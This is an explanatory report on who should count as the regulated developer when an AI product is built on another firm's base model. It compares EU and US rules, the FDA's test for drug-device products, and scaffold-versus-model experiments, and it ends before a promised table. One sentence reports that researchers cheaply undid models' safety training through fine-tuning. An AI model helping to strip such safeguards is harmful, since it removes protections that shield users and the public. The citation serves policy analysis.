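# Who Counts as the Regulated Developer When an AI Product Is Built on Someone Else's Base Model

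## The layers of an AI product and the idea of a regulated developer

Many companies that sell an AI product did not train the model inside it. A small number of firms train large general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini, and either sell access to them or publish them for download. Thousands of other organisations adapt these models and sell the result for a narrower purpose such as legal research, coding or health care. The law tends to place its duties on one party, which a statute may call the manufacturer, the provider or the developer. When several firms have each made part of a product, it is often unclear which of them the term covers, and therefore which of them has to test the product.

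### The layers, and a clinic's triage assistant

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) describes how developers build AI products in stages. In pre-training, a developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio through a neural network, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. This adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections and so shape its output. Further training refines the model, and a developer then combines it with other software to make a product people can use. In the report's example, GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is the product built around it, with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Different companies sometimes carry out different stages. A large trained model that others build on is called a base model, though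 US and medical sources often call it a "foundation model".

In an invented case, a clinic puts a triage assistant on its website. Patients type in their symptoms, and the assistant sorts them into emergency, same-day appointment or care at home. The clinic bought the assistant from a health software company, which wrote the standing instructions that go to the model with every message, connected it to the clinic's calendar and a library of clinical guidelines, and added a filter for unsafe answers. The underlying model comes from a large AI laboratory, which runs it on its own computers and charges by use. A medical data firm, between the laboratory and the software company, had the laboratory's model trained further on 50,000 transcripts of calls to nurses.

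The laboratory is the model provider, the data firm is the fine-tuner, the software company is the scaffold builder, and the clinic is the deployer. Scaffolding is the software around a model that does not change the model's weights, including prompts, tools, memory, document retrieval, checks and the user interface. One firm can fill several of these roles, and the terms for them vary. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) counts both the fine-tuner and the scaffold builder as "downstream developers", so the word "developer" alone does not identify the layer.

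Fine-tuning means training an already trained model on new and usually much smaller data, which changes its weights. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies examples of the wanted answers. In reinforcement learning, the trainer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Some methods freeze the original weights and train a small add-on, called an adapter, which works only when attached to them. A fine-tuner need not possess the weights. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the model provider supplies the model and the computing while the customer supplies data and expertise. The data firm in the example works in this way, uploading transcripts and receiving access to an altered model that it never holds on its own machines. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training. Williams and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers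 cheaply undid this training while keeping most of the model's abilities, and others in which harmless, commonly used datasets weakened it by accident.

Several laws measure training in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are additions and multiplications. Training a standard language model takes roughly 6 × N × T FLOP, where N is the number of weights and T is the number of tokens (word fragments) processed. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses this approximation for its own experiments. For each weight and token, running the model forwards takes about two operations and working out how to adjust it takes about four. Reinforcement learning takes more, eight to ten operations, because the model must first generate the text on which it then trains. A model with 100 billion weights, pre-trained on 10 trillion tokens, takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. If the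 50,000 nurse calls run to 1,000 tokens each and the data firm trains on them three times, its fine-tune takes about 9 × 10^19 FLOP, or one part in 67,000. At the top end, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, lists a run of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 4 and estimates that training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Outsiders often cannot check such figures, and some developers disclosed so little that Epoch AI had to infer their training compute from benchmark scores.

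### What each party can see and change

In the clinic's case the model is rented, and the division looks roughly like this.

| Part of the product | Who can see it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's weights and original training data | Laboratory | Laboratory |
| Nurse-call transcripts | Data firm, and the laboratory as host of the training run | Data firm |
| Fine-tuned weights | Laboratory | Laboratory, or the data firm by ordering another run |
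| Instructions, guideline library, filter, calendar link | Software company; the laboratory receives the instructions as text | Software company |
| Patients' messages and logs | Clinic and software company; the laboratory as far as its contract allows | Clinic and software company set what they keep |
| Which patients use it, and what staff do with the result | Clinic | Clinic |

If the laboratory instead published the weights for download, the data firm and the software company could inspect and retrain the model themselves. Williams and colleagues point out that this may make them better able to find and fix risks they have introduced. The laboratory would lose most of its oversight of what others do with the model.

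### What a law settles when it names a developer

Naming the regulated developer determines who must test the product before release, write the documentation, report incidents, repair faults and, in some regimes, compensate injured people. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) sets out how the EU's AI Act divides this work. The maker of a high-risk system must show before use that the system meets the Act's safety requirements. The maker of a general-purpose model must document its training and testing and pass information to firms that build on it. If the model poses systemic risk, its maker must also evaluate it, guard against misuse and report serious incidents. An organisation that uses a high-risk system must follow the instructions, provide competent human oversight, check the quality of input data, keep logs and suspend the system when a risk emerges.

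If a rule names the software company as the developer, the company must test the assistant on realistic patients and document a model whose training data it has never seen. It can do that only if the laboratory tells it enough about the model. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, centres his framework on this flow of information. Firms near the customer need to know how suppliers built the components, and they need a way to report faults back up the chain to whoever can fix them. Naming one party therefore does little unless statute or contract gives the others a reason to cooperate.

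People often run together three separate questions here: which rulebook applies, who must comply with it, and who pays if someone gets hurt.

Which rules apply to an AI product, and which agency is in charge, depends largely on what the product does. Brown gives the example of a tool that reads chest X-rays for signs of cancer and includes another company's voice recognition model. Britain's medicines and devices regulator assesses the tool's safety, but the data protection regulator, the equality regulator and the body that inspects hospitals may also want to see documentation of the models inside it. Knowing which regulators are involved does not settle which company must answer to them.

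Each law sets its own rules on who must comply, so the responsible party may differ from one law to another. For example, the software company might be the manufacturer under device law while the clinic is responsible for patients' personal data.

Liability for harm follows different rules. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, explain that US product liability law applies to every party in the chain of commerce and leaves them to divide the damages among themselves. A component supplier is liable only if the component itself was defective, if integration made it defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in the integration. Applying this rule requires a court to tell the component from the finished product. Wang and colleagues doubt that a court can do so once someone has fine-tuned the model, since no one can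 cleanly separate the laboratory's part of the result from the data firm's. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that in Europe the revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability (liability without proof of fault) to makers of defective components and software. The laboratory could therefore be sued even if it had no duties under a device statute.

### Four grounds for choosing a party

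Suppose a patient with tightness across her chest writes to the triage assistant in a language that was rare in the laboratory's training data, and the assistant classes her as suitable for care at home. There are at least four grounds for deciding which party the law should have made responsible for preventing this, and they do not all lead to the same party.

One is knowledge of the risk. The laboratory probably knows that its model does worse in less common languages, which Bengio and colleagues list among the weaknesses of current systems. The data firm knows that all its transcripts were in English, and the clinic knows that a fifth of its patients speak the other language at home, but nobody knows all three facts. Reed and colleagues say such gaps persist because firms keep what they know confidential, a firm may be unaware that it has created a risk, and some risks arise only when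 one firm's work is combined with another's, as happened here.

The software company has the most practical power to change the product, which favors treating it as the developer. Only the laboratory can retrain the base model, but that would take months. The software company could add a rule tomorrow that sends any message mentioning the chest to a nurse. The clinic could switch the assistant off but could not repair it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns of software firms that have pushed risk management onto their users, and argues that risk management suffers when one party has responsibility and another has practical control.

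If responsibility depends on who could foresee the use, it falls mainly on the parties closest to the patient. The software company chose triage, the data firm trained the model for it, and the clinic chose whom to serve. The laboratory sold a model that someone else might use for children's stories or tax advice. Wang and colleagues note that foreseeability is a basic limit on legal liability in most settings, and that courts do not blame telephone makers for crimes planned by phone. The comparison is a little too generous to the laboratory, because a telephone maker does not run every call through its own servers. Wang and colleagues also reject any exemption for model providers, because the providers keep control of core parts of the system and customers depend on so few of them.

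The laboratory also has the staff, money and technical skill needed to comply. Brown warns that small businesses selling directly to customers may lack the power, access or capability to deal with every risk. The number of developers to supervise also matters. Williams and colleagues report over 900,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face, many of them apparently modified versions of others, and growth in Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service from about 1,000 customer organisations to 18,000 within 2023. An agency that can monitor a dozen laboratories cannot inspect every fine-tuner.

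Reed and colleagues cite an argument that accountability makes sense only where one party has both knowledge and control. In the clinic's case, each party has both for some part of the product, but none has both for the whole. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) follows that logic, giving each party the tasks for which it has the information, the capability or the opportunity to act. This is sensible, but it works less well for tasks that two firms could each do, because both may reasonably assume that the other was better placed. The chest-pain rule is an example, since the clinic could have asked for it and the software company could have written it unasked. Lawmakers who want a single regulated developer have to rank the grounds for responsibility, and that ranking largely determines whether they regulate model providers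 or the firms downstream.

### Models, systems and the edge between them

Some laws give one set of duties to suppliers of AI models and another to suppliers of AI systems. The AI Act does this, and one of its recitals explains that a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. But it can be unclear whether a particular component is part of the model or an addition that makes it a system.

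Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms but only 43 of models. Many of the official definitions derive from documents of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Between 2019 and 2024, the OECD went from describing a "model" as a representation of the outside world to describing it as the component that does the reasoning. It also stated that its definition of an AI system deliberately does not address liability. The EU then based binding duties on closely related wording.

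Their own proposal is narrow. It defines a model as the trained parameters (the weights) plus the architecture needed to run them, and a system as one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration that joins the parts. In the clinic's product, the standing instructions, the guideline library and the calendar link all belong to the system. The nurse-call fine-tune belongs to the model, even if it is a separate adapter, because an adapter consists of trained parameters and cannot work alone. The filter is harder to classify. A list of forbidden phrases would be only a system component, while a trained classifier doing the same job has its own parameters and might count as part of a model. Laboratories add to the confusion because they often bundle filters and standing instructions with the weights and call the whole thing a model.

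Sun and colleagues write that when the boundary is vague, duties may fall on the wrong firm, two firms may do the same compliance work, or nobody may do it. The boundary can also matter to criminal liability. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a companion app that ran on another company's language model, of producing obscene materials for profit. They argued that the capacity for sexual content was inherent in the model and that their app merely exposed it. The court focused on what they had done around the model, including changing the system prompt and configuring safety constraints, and held them responsible. Both have appealed.

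The Italian data protection authority faced the opposite difficulty with its 2023 order against ChatGPT. It objected, among other things, to the personal data OpenAI had used in training, but its order restricted the service. OpenAI restored access after adding disclosures and user-rights tools, and did not say publicly whether it had removed the data from the model. Because OpenAI owned both the service and the model, the authority could at least raise the matter with OpenAI. If the order had been against the clinic's software company, that company could not have changed the model's weights.

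A definition of this kind shows which layer someone has altered, but not when an alteration is large enough to make a new model with a new responsible party, a question Sun and colleagues say they leave open. The European Commission's guidelines set the threshold at one third of the FLOP that went into the original model. The nurse-call fine-tune would fall short of that threshold by a factor of more than 20,000, regardless of how it changed the model's safety training.

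## Drug-device combinations: the primary-mode-of-action test

A stent, a small mesh tube that holds an artery open, is a medical device. If its maker coats it with a drug that seeps into the artery wall, it becomes a "combination product", which is both a device and a drug. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has different rules and staff for each, and since 1990 the law has required it to assign combination products according to their "primary mode of action", roughly the action that contributes most to the medical effect. The FDA uses this test only to decide which of its offices leads the review, and the same company answers for the product whichever office gets it. The test is therefore not a precedent for finding the layer of the clinic's triage assistant that matters most and regulating whoever made it.

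### Why the FDA needed a test

One FDA centre reviews most drugs, another most devices and a third most biological products, such as vaccines. Drug and device requirements differ widely, as the federal appeals court in Washington explained in *Genus Medical Technologies LLC v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (D.C. Circuit, 2021). The maker of a new drug must show in clinical trials that the drug is safe and effective. Device law sorts products into three classes by risk and generally requires comparable approval only for the riskiest. Genus, which makes a barium drink for X-ray examinations, estimated that getting the drink through review as a device would cost about $60,000. It expected approval as a drug to cost more than $500,000, plus over $186,000 a year afterwards.

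The legal definitions of drug and device also overlap, because every device fits the definition of a drug. Both definitions cover articles intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. A device must also be an instrument, implement or similar article, and it must not achieve its primary intended purposes through chemical action in or on the body or by being metabolised.

In 1990 Congress told the FDA to assign combination products by their primary mode of action but did not define the term. *Definition of Primary Mode of Action of a Combination Product* (Federal Register, 2005) gives the agency's reasons for a rule defining it. Companies usually ask for an assignment early in development, when neither they nor the FDA may know which action will matter most, and some products have two unrelated actions. Slightly different products could also end up in different centres for reasons outsiders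 found hard to follow.

### The definitions and the tie-breaker

A combination product includes at least two different types of product, which can be drugs, devices or biological products. The maker may combine the parts into a single item, such as a drug-coated stent, or pack them in one box. It may also sell them separately if the label of one names a specific approved partner, both are necessary for the intended effect, and the partner's own label would have to change. A syringe sold filled with a drug is a combination product, but a general-purpose syringe sold empty is only a device.

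The 2005 rule defines a mode of action as the means by which a product achieves its intended therapeutic effect, where "therapeutic" includes diagnosis and prevention. Each part of the product, called a constituent part, contributes exactly one mode. The FDA first checks whether the part has a biological mode. If it doesn't and it meets the device definition, it has a device mode. Any remaining part that meets the drug definition has a drug mode. The FDA checks for a drug mode last because the drug definition is so broad that nearly every part would otherwise have one.

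The primary mode of action is the single mode that provides the most important therapeutic action, meaning the one expected to contribute most to the overall intended effects. The FDA considers the intended use of the whole product, the purpose of each part, how long each part contributes, and any available data. It uses no formula or percentage. The agency needs only "reasonable certainty", which it considers met when knowledgeable experts would not doubt the answer.

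If the FDA cannot reach that certainty, it applies a two-step algorithm, which is still in *Designated agency component* in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations. Under the first step, the product goes to the centre that already regulates combination products raising similar questions of safety and effectiveness. If no centre regulates such products, it goes to the centre with the most expertise on its most significant safety and effectiveness questions. At this second step, the FDA may consider which part is riskier, whether the device has a novel design and whether the drug is a new molecule. Whether a drug is old and off-patent does not affect the product's primary mode of action, but the drug's familiarity can count at this step.

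A company that wants a binding answer files a request for designation. RAPS's *International Combination Products*, a handbook for regulatory staff, explains that the request can be at most 15 pages, including attachments, and must recommend a centre. If the FDA does not reply within 60 days of filing, the company's recommendation takes effect.

### A stent, a disc and a contact lens

The first hypothetical product in the Federal Register notice is a coated stent. Its metal mesh holds an artery open after surgeons have widened it, and its drug discourages new tissue from growing over the mesh and blocking the artery again. The device centre leads the review because the FDA judged the mesh more important than the drug, which mainly counteracts a reaction to the implant and so improves on an uncoated stent.

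In the second example, a surgeon implants a disc that slowly releases chemotherapy at the site of a tumour. The disc is also a device, and it controls the release, but the implant's purpose is to stop the tumour coming back. The drug does that, so the drug centre leads. In both cases, the FDA evidently based its decision on why the patient had the implant, not on which part was bulkier or harder to make.

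The primary-mode-of-action test does not resolve a third example, a contact lens that corrects vision and also releases a drug for glaucoma, because neither action serves the other. In this example, no centre has yet reviewed a combination that treats both conditions, so the first step of the algorithm, which relies on precedent, gives no answer. At the second step the FDA picks the drug centre, because the hard questions concern the drug's manufacture and performance, while a vision-correcting lens is routine. If another company later submits an identical lens, it goes to the drug centre at the first step, by precedent.

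The FDA also accepted that one product with two intended uses might be assigned to two different centres if its primary mode of action differed between those uses.

### Disputes over a skin wash and a barium drink

In all three examples, the two parts are easy to tell apart and the legal category of each is obvious. The long dispute over Diphoterine Skin Wash shows what can happen when this is unclear. Prevor, a French company, sells the product as a spray for workers splashed with acid or alkali. The liquid is about 96% water and 4% diphoterine, a compound that neutralises both. Prevor had sold it as a device abroad since 1996, and in August 2009 asked the FDA to treat it as one in the United States. The company argued that washing the chemical off the skin, a physical action, accounted for about 90% of the effect, and neutralising it for about 10%.

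The FDA decided that the pressurised can was a device, that the liquid was a drug because it worked "at least in part" by chemical action, and that the liquid contributed more than the can. In *Prevor v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (2012), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found this arbitrary, because the statutory test is whether a product achieves its *primary* purposes chemically and the FDA had not explained why neutralising was a primary purpose. The FDA reconsidered and reached the same result, now saying that chemical action "meaningfully contributes to" preventing burns. *Prevor v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (2014) rejected that as well, because contributing to a result is less than achieving it, but the judge refused to order the FDA to call the product a device.

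In January 2015 the FDA assigned Diphoterine to its drug centre for the third time. Its letter, *Diphoterine Skin Wash, Request for Designation* (2015), cites Prevor's own experiments as evidence against the company's position. In one, Prevor added liquid to a small beaker of strong alkali and let it overflow. Lowering the pH from 14 to 9 took 68 ml of Diphoterine or 149 ml of water. In the other, the beaker's contents stayed in the mixture, and the same fall in pH took 2.25 litres of Diphoterine. Prevor calculated that water would have needed about 1,000 litres. The company had meant to show that physical displacement accounted for most of the effect. The FDA answered that a liquid over 400 times as effective as water was plainly working by chemistry, and that pouring into a beaker did not resemble spraying skin.

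The letter then explains that each constituent part has only one mode of action, so once the FDA has classed the liquid as a drug, all of its effects count on the drug side, including the washing. The FDA can then compare the liquid only with the can, which just sprays. Prevor's 90/10 split would not have helped at that stage even if it had been right, because the FDA compares parts, and classifying the liquid as a drug had more or less decided the outcome.

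Device makers had complained for years that the FDA leaned towards classifying combination products as drugs. Congress responded in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. According to the FDA Law Blog, the Act copied the 2005 definition into the statute almost unchanged and told the FDA to review a combination product under a single application "whenever appropriate", which it often did already. The new provision bars the agency from finding a drug or biological primary mode of action "solely because" a product has any chemical action in or on the body.

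This limit is modest because the FDA can nearly always give a second reason. In FDAnews' *Cures Act Leaves Combination Product Issues Unresolved* (2017), David Fox, a former counsel to the FDA's combination products programme, said that products involving chemical action still almost always went to the drug centre. The law firm Finnegan reports that in 2015 the agency assigned 185 combination applications to the drug centre, 126 to the device centre and 39 to the biological centre. These totals don't show whether the assignments were biased, because prefilled syringes and other delivery devices belong with drugs however the test is read.

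The Genus case was about whether a product was a drug or a device, a question that comes before its primary mode of action. The FDA conceded that Genus's barium drink appeared to meet the device definition, but it regulated all such imaging agents as drugs for consistency. In April 2021 the D.C. Circuit held that the agency could not do this, because the narrower device definition prevails over the broader drug one. Law Street Media's *D.C. Circuit* reports that Judge Pillard agreed with the result but thought the majority "overshoots" by removing all overlap between the definitions. At the end of 2022 Congress classified contrast agents, radioactive drugs and certain over-the-counter drugs as drugs regardless of their mechanism, and the FDA dropped most of its plans to reclassify products as devices. Citeline's *Contrast Agents Regain ‘Drug’ Status* reports that eye products remained subject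 to the ruling.

### The company that answers to the FDA

None of these arguments was about which company had to comply. Prevor and Genus would each have been the responsible company whether its product was regulated as a drug or a device, and they went to court over the cost and difficulty of the regulatory route. In the 2005 notice, the FDA told commenters twice that the primary mode of action determines only which centre leads the review. It does not formally determine the type of application, and the agency may still require separate applications for separate parts. In practice, the lead centre strongly influences the route, which is why companies contest the assignment.

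The responsible company is the applicant, which asks for permission to sell the product. FDA guidance (2018) distinguishes two kinds of applicant. A "combination product applicant" holds the only application for the product, or all the applications for its parts. A "constituent part applicant" holds an application for one part while a different company holds the application for another. If a stent maker buys its coating from a pharmaceutical company and files a single application, the stent maker is responsible for both the metal and the coating. If the FDA had assigned coated stents to its drug centre in 2005, the same stent maker would have filed there.

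The FDA doesn't need to decide who contributed most to a product because it controls entry to the market. No one may sell a new coated stent until a company has applied for approval, and by applying that company accepts responsibility. A law that lets AI products go on sale without prior permission has no applicant to hold responsible, so its drafters have to define the responsible party.

### Rules that reach more than one company

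Two sets of rules do depend on a combination product's individual parts. Both are in Part 4 of the FDA's regulations, *Regulation of Combination Products* (2024). The first half covers manufacturing, and the second covers safety reporting after a product goes on sale.

Drugs and devices have separate manufacturing rules, and each part of a combination product must still meet its own. A factory that makes only the drug for a coated stent follows the drug rules. A factory that combines the two can follow both sets in full, or follow one in full and add listed provisions from the other. Under the second option, a device maker adds drug requirements such as stability testing and expiry dates, while a drug maker adds the device rules on design control. These rules apply whichever centre leads the review, because a stent assigned to the device centre still carries a drug that can degrade.

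Before its 2016 rule, the FDA applied the separate drug, device and biological reporting rules to combination products, each with its own standards and deadlines (Federal Register, 2016). Under the 2016 rule, a company that holds the application for the whole product files the safety reports required for that type of application, plus others that depend on the product's contents, such as field alerts if it contains a drug and deviation reports if it contains a biological product.

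When different companies hold the applications, the eCFR's *What information must you share with other constituent part applicants* also requires a company that receives information about a death, a serious injury or an adverse experience associated with the combination to pass it to the other company within five calendar days. It must keep a copy of what it sent, the dates on which it received and sent the information, and the other company's name and address. For example, one company might sell a drug in vials and another an injector whose label names that drug. If a hospital tells the injector company on 1 June that a patient has died of an overdose, the injector company has until 6 June to tell the drug company. The drug company may know something the injector company does not, such as that the drug's concentration changed in May.

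The duty applies only between applicants. A firm that moulds a plastic part for the injector, or sells the drug's active ingredient in bulk, holds no application for either product, so the duty does not apply to it.

### Software joined to a drug

Drug companies also distribute software alongside their products, such as an app that counts a patient's inhaler doses and explains what the numbers mean. In September 2023 draft guidance on prescription drug use-related software, the FDA proposed to treat such an app's output as labelling for the drug if the drug company or someone acting on its behalf distributes the app. Much of this output would count as promotional labelling, which the company submits to the FDA when it first uses it. To claim that the software itself improved patients' results, the company would need evidence, and the claim could go into the drug's approved labelling.

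If an unconnected software firm publishes an identical app on its own initiative, that framework does not apply, though device law may, depending on what the app does. The rules for the same app therefore depend on who distributes it, whereas the primary-mode test depends only on the product. Considering the distributor comes closer to identifying a responsible company. But if the drug company put a chatbot built on a rented language model into its inhaler app, the proposal would seem to make the company responsible for text that it did not write and could not list in advance.

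### A primary layer for AI products

If a legislature borrowed the test for AI, it would hold the maker of the "primary layer" responsible. The triage assistant exists to sort patients correctly, so its primary layer would be the one that contributes most to correct sorting. Part of the FDA's reasoning about the skin wash was that the liquid would still help without the can. Similarly, the laboratory's model could still attempt triage without the software company's scaffold if a patient asked it, but the scaffold could not even read the message without a model. By this reasoning the model is the primary layer, and the laboratory would be responsible for nearly every product built on it, including bedtime story generators.

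Some people would welcome that result, because an improvement to a base model reaches every product built on it. A binding letter within 60 days would also be very useful to a software company that wants to know its duties while it can still change the design.

A layer's share in a product's success is a poor guide to who could have prevented its failure. In the case of the woman with the tight chest, the software company could have prevented it, however much of the sorting the laboratory's model did. Likewise, a stent's coating can be the secondary action and still be what harms the patient. This matters much less for stents, because one applicant answers for both the metal and the coating, and the device centre can consult the drug centre. When the FDA makes a mistaken assignment, the product gets less suitable reviewers, but the same mistake in an AI law could leave the software company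 with no duties at all.

The boundaries are also harder to draw for AI products. Drug and device modes of action exclude each other by definition, yet it took more than five years and two lawsuits to classify one can of liquid. Nobody can separate the data firm's fine-tune from the laboratory's model the way a chemist can separate a coating from a stent. Researchers can swap models and scaffolds and measure the difference, but the result varies with the task and would soon change. According to RAPS, an FDA designation covers only the product described in the request, and a change in composition or intended use may call for a new one. A software company that moved to a rival laboratory's model in March and added the chest-pain rule in July would have changed its product's composition twice in half a year.

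The whole FDA analysis depends on intended use, and the laboratory sells its model for no particular purpose. That makes it more like the maker of an empty syringe. The FDA regulates the empty syringe as a device in its own right, and its maker does not become responsible for every drug a nurse later puts in it. On this comparison, the laboratory would owe duties for the model itself, and the software company would owe them for triage. The EU's AI Act divides duties in a similar way. The comparison is inexact in one respect, because a language model largely composes the answer, while a syringe has no influence on the dose.

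The FDA's tie-breaker, expertise on the most significant safety question, may be more useful to AI law than its main test because a regulator can assess expertise without dividing credit for a product's success. The FDA uses the tie-breaker to choose one centre for a whole product, but a legislature could apply it to each risk separately. The laboratory is best placed to find out whether its model will explain how to culture a pathogen, and the software company, with the clinic's records, is best placed to find out whether the assistant misses heart attacks in patients who write in Portuguese.

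The duty to share reports would need the least adaptation. If the clinic told the software company that the woman had been admitted with a heart attack, the software company would have five days to inform the laboratory and the data firm. The laboratory might recognise a weakness that it had already seen in two other customers' products. But Part 4 works because every company it binds has filed an application, so the FDA already knows who they are and which product they share. The laboratory and the data firm have filed nothing, so a rule copied word for word would bind neither of them. To include them, the legislature would have to define which suppliers the rule covers.

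## Experiments on how much the base model and the scaffold each contribute

A law modelled on the FDA's primary-mode-of-action test would need a way to identify an AI product's primary layer. Since 2025, researchers have often tried to measure each layer's contribution by swapping models and scaffolds, with very different results. One group puts the scaffold's share at 1.5%, while another finds that scores vary several times as much between scaffolds as between models.

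The simplest experiment is to run one model in several scaffolds on the same tasks. To compare models, researchers run several of them in one scaffold. Neither design shows whether a scaffold that helps one model would hinder another. To test this, researchers run every model in every scaffold, and they repeat each run because a language model rarely performs exactly the same way twice.

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, use such a grid ("harness" is another word for scaffold). They treat each score as a sum:

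score = overall average + model effect + scaffold effect + interaction + rerun difference

The model effect is how far a model's average score across all scaffolds lies from the overall average, and the scaffold effect is how far a scaffold's average across all models lies from it. The interaction is whatever a pairing gains or loses beyond those two effects. Squaring each term and summing the squares over all runs gives how much each source contributes to the variation in scores.

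### Gains without retraining

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), which predates most of these grids, tried to measure how much a model improves from what developers do to it after its main training. It covered web browsing, worked examples in the prompt, programs that run a model as an agent, ways of choosing among many answers, and fine-tuning. Because different papers had tested these techniques on different tasks, it converted every improvement into training compute. Its "compute-equivalent gain" is C′/C, where C is the compute that trained the model and C′ is the compute needed to train a model that does equally well without the technique. If a model trained with 10^24 FLOP does as well in a scaffold as a bare model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the gain is 5.

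One of their examples is LATS, a scaffold that has a model try several next steps, rate them and follow up the promising ones. On a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 in LATS beat GPT-4 with a few solved examples in its prompt. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 had taken about ten times as much compute to train, so the gain from LATS was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training compute. But LATS used about 80 times as much compute to answer each problem.

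Most of the techniques they surveyed had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. Any fine-tuning involved typically cost less than 1% of the original training. They warned that rules triggered by large training runs would miss these improvements, which far more people can afford. The clinic's software company, for instance, adds no training FLOP, however good its scaffold is.

Davidson and colleagues acknowledged weaknesses in their measure. They ran no experiments of their own, and the researchers whose results they used had reason to choose tests that made their techniques look good. A very large gain may only mean that extra training does little on a particular test. On one mathematics benchmark, their trend line gave fine-tuning combined with majority voting a gain of 1,200,000, and they admitted that some of these estimates looked implausible. The measure also fails when training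 cannot substitute for the scaffold. A model with no link to the clinic's calendar can't book an appointment, no matter how much compute was used to train it.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Later experiments mostly compare scores directly. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service, with 21,730 runs in total. Scaffolds designed for a task usually beat a general-purpose one, scoring higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on reproducing the results of scientific papers and in 11 of 12 on repairing software. On web tasks, however, Claude models did better in one specialised scaffold and OpenAI's models in another.

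The paper-reproduction benchmark, CORE-Bench, soon produced a more extreme case. Kapoor (2025), in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, reports scores for two Claude models in two scaffolds, his group's CORE-Agent and Anthropic's Claude Code. Opus 4.1 scored 51% in CORE-Agent and 42% in Claude Code. The newer Opus 4.5 scored 42% in CORE-Agent and 78% in Claude Code. Switching to Claude Code lowered the older model's score by 9 points and raised the newer model's by 36. Testing only in CORE-Agent would have made the newer model look worse.

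Kapoor wasn't sure why. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work in Claude Code, in which case some of the scaffold's apparent contribution comes from the model's weights. Alternatively, CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, may have hindered a stronger one.

Most of the leaderboard's results come from single runs, because repeating them would have cost too much. Liu and Han (2026) show the risk of this in *What Does a Harness Buy?*. They ran seven models in three scaffolds on software repair tasks, then repeated the runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, repeating a run changed whether a task passed in 13% of cases at the median. Changing the scaffold also changed 13%, and changing the model changed 26%. Claude Code had no clear advantage with Anthropic's own Opus 5.5. It passed 36, 37 and 36 of the 45 tasks in three runs, compared with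 37 and 38 for the other two scaffolds.

Liu and Han did find real scaffold effects in particular pairings of model and scaffold. With one model, the OpenCode scaffold trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points on a larger set of tasks. With another model, it led one of those two by 14 points on the hardest 45 tasks. OpenCode may have trailed because it did not ask the model to continue when an answer hit the length limit. Of the 34 attempts that ended that way, 33 failed.

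The pattern was similar on medical tasks. Wang, Zhao and Ding ran five models in five scaffolds on 107 tasks, three times each. The tasks included calculating clinical risk scores, finding a fact in a long patient history, screening for clinical trials and resolving insurance denials in a browser. Averaged over the four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variation in scores, the scaffold for 12%, their interaction for 12% and differences between reruns for 18%. On the patient-history questions, the scaffold and the interaction together accounted for 40%.

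Scaffolds often did better because they produced an answer more often. On the calculations and the patient histories, the share of attempts ending in an answer differed between scaffolds by as much as 54 percentage points. On the questions that every scaffold answered, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points.

### Why the shares disagree

For *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues ran agents more than 25,000 times across eight scientific domains, from molecular simulation to identifying unknown compounds. The base model's reasoning ability, measured with separate questions, accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation, while the scaffold accounted for 1.5%. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for three models in three scaffolds on long coding tasks, where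 the variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models.

Both results can be right, because the share of variation that the model or scaffold explains depends on how different the tested models and scaffolds are. Ríos-García and colleagues compared only two scaffolds, both common and fairly simple, while their models ranged from a 2024 version of GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the coding experiment, switching models within a scaffold changed the score by at most 5 points, so model choice could explain little of the variation. The selection of models also affected the medical results. On the patient-history questions, the model mattered more than the scaffold across all five models, but less across the three in the main results.

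The estimated benefit of pairing a model with a scaffold can also depend on which other models are included. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), which covers ten models and seven scaffolds, leaving out one model cut another's apparent bonus in one scaffold from 4.6 points to 1.9.

The results also depend on which variables are controlled for. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reanalysed the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's data and found that scaffolds explained more of the variation than models did, after controlling for the benchmark and the cost of each run. But stronger models tend to cost more, so controlling for cost probably understates the models' contribution.

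*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested a preregistered prediction that scaffolds matter less as models improve, and rejected it. The test used 139 questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest Anthropic model in the study, and 6 points for GPT-5.5. The 28-point gap excludes attempts spoiled by a software fault, and counting those as failures reduces it to 14.

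### Dividing the credit for one score

Even perfect measurements would leave a problem of arithmetic. The scores below are invented.

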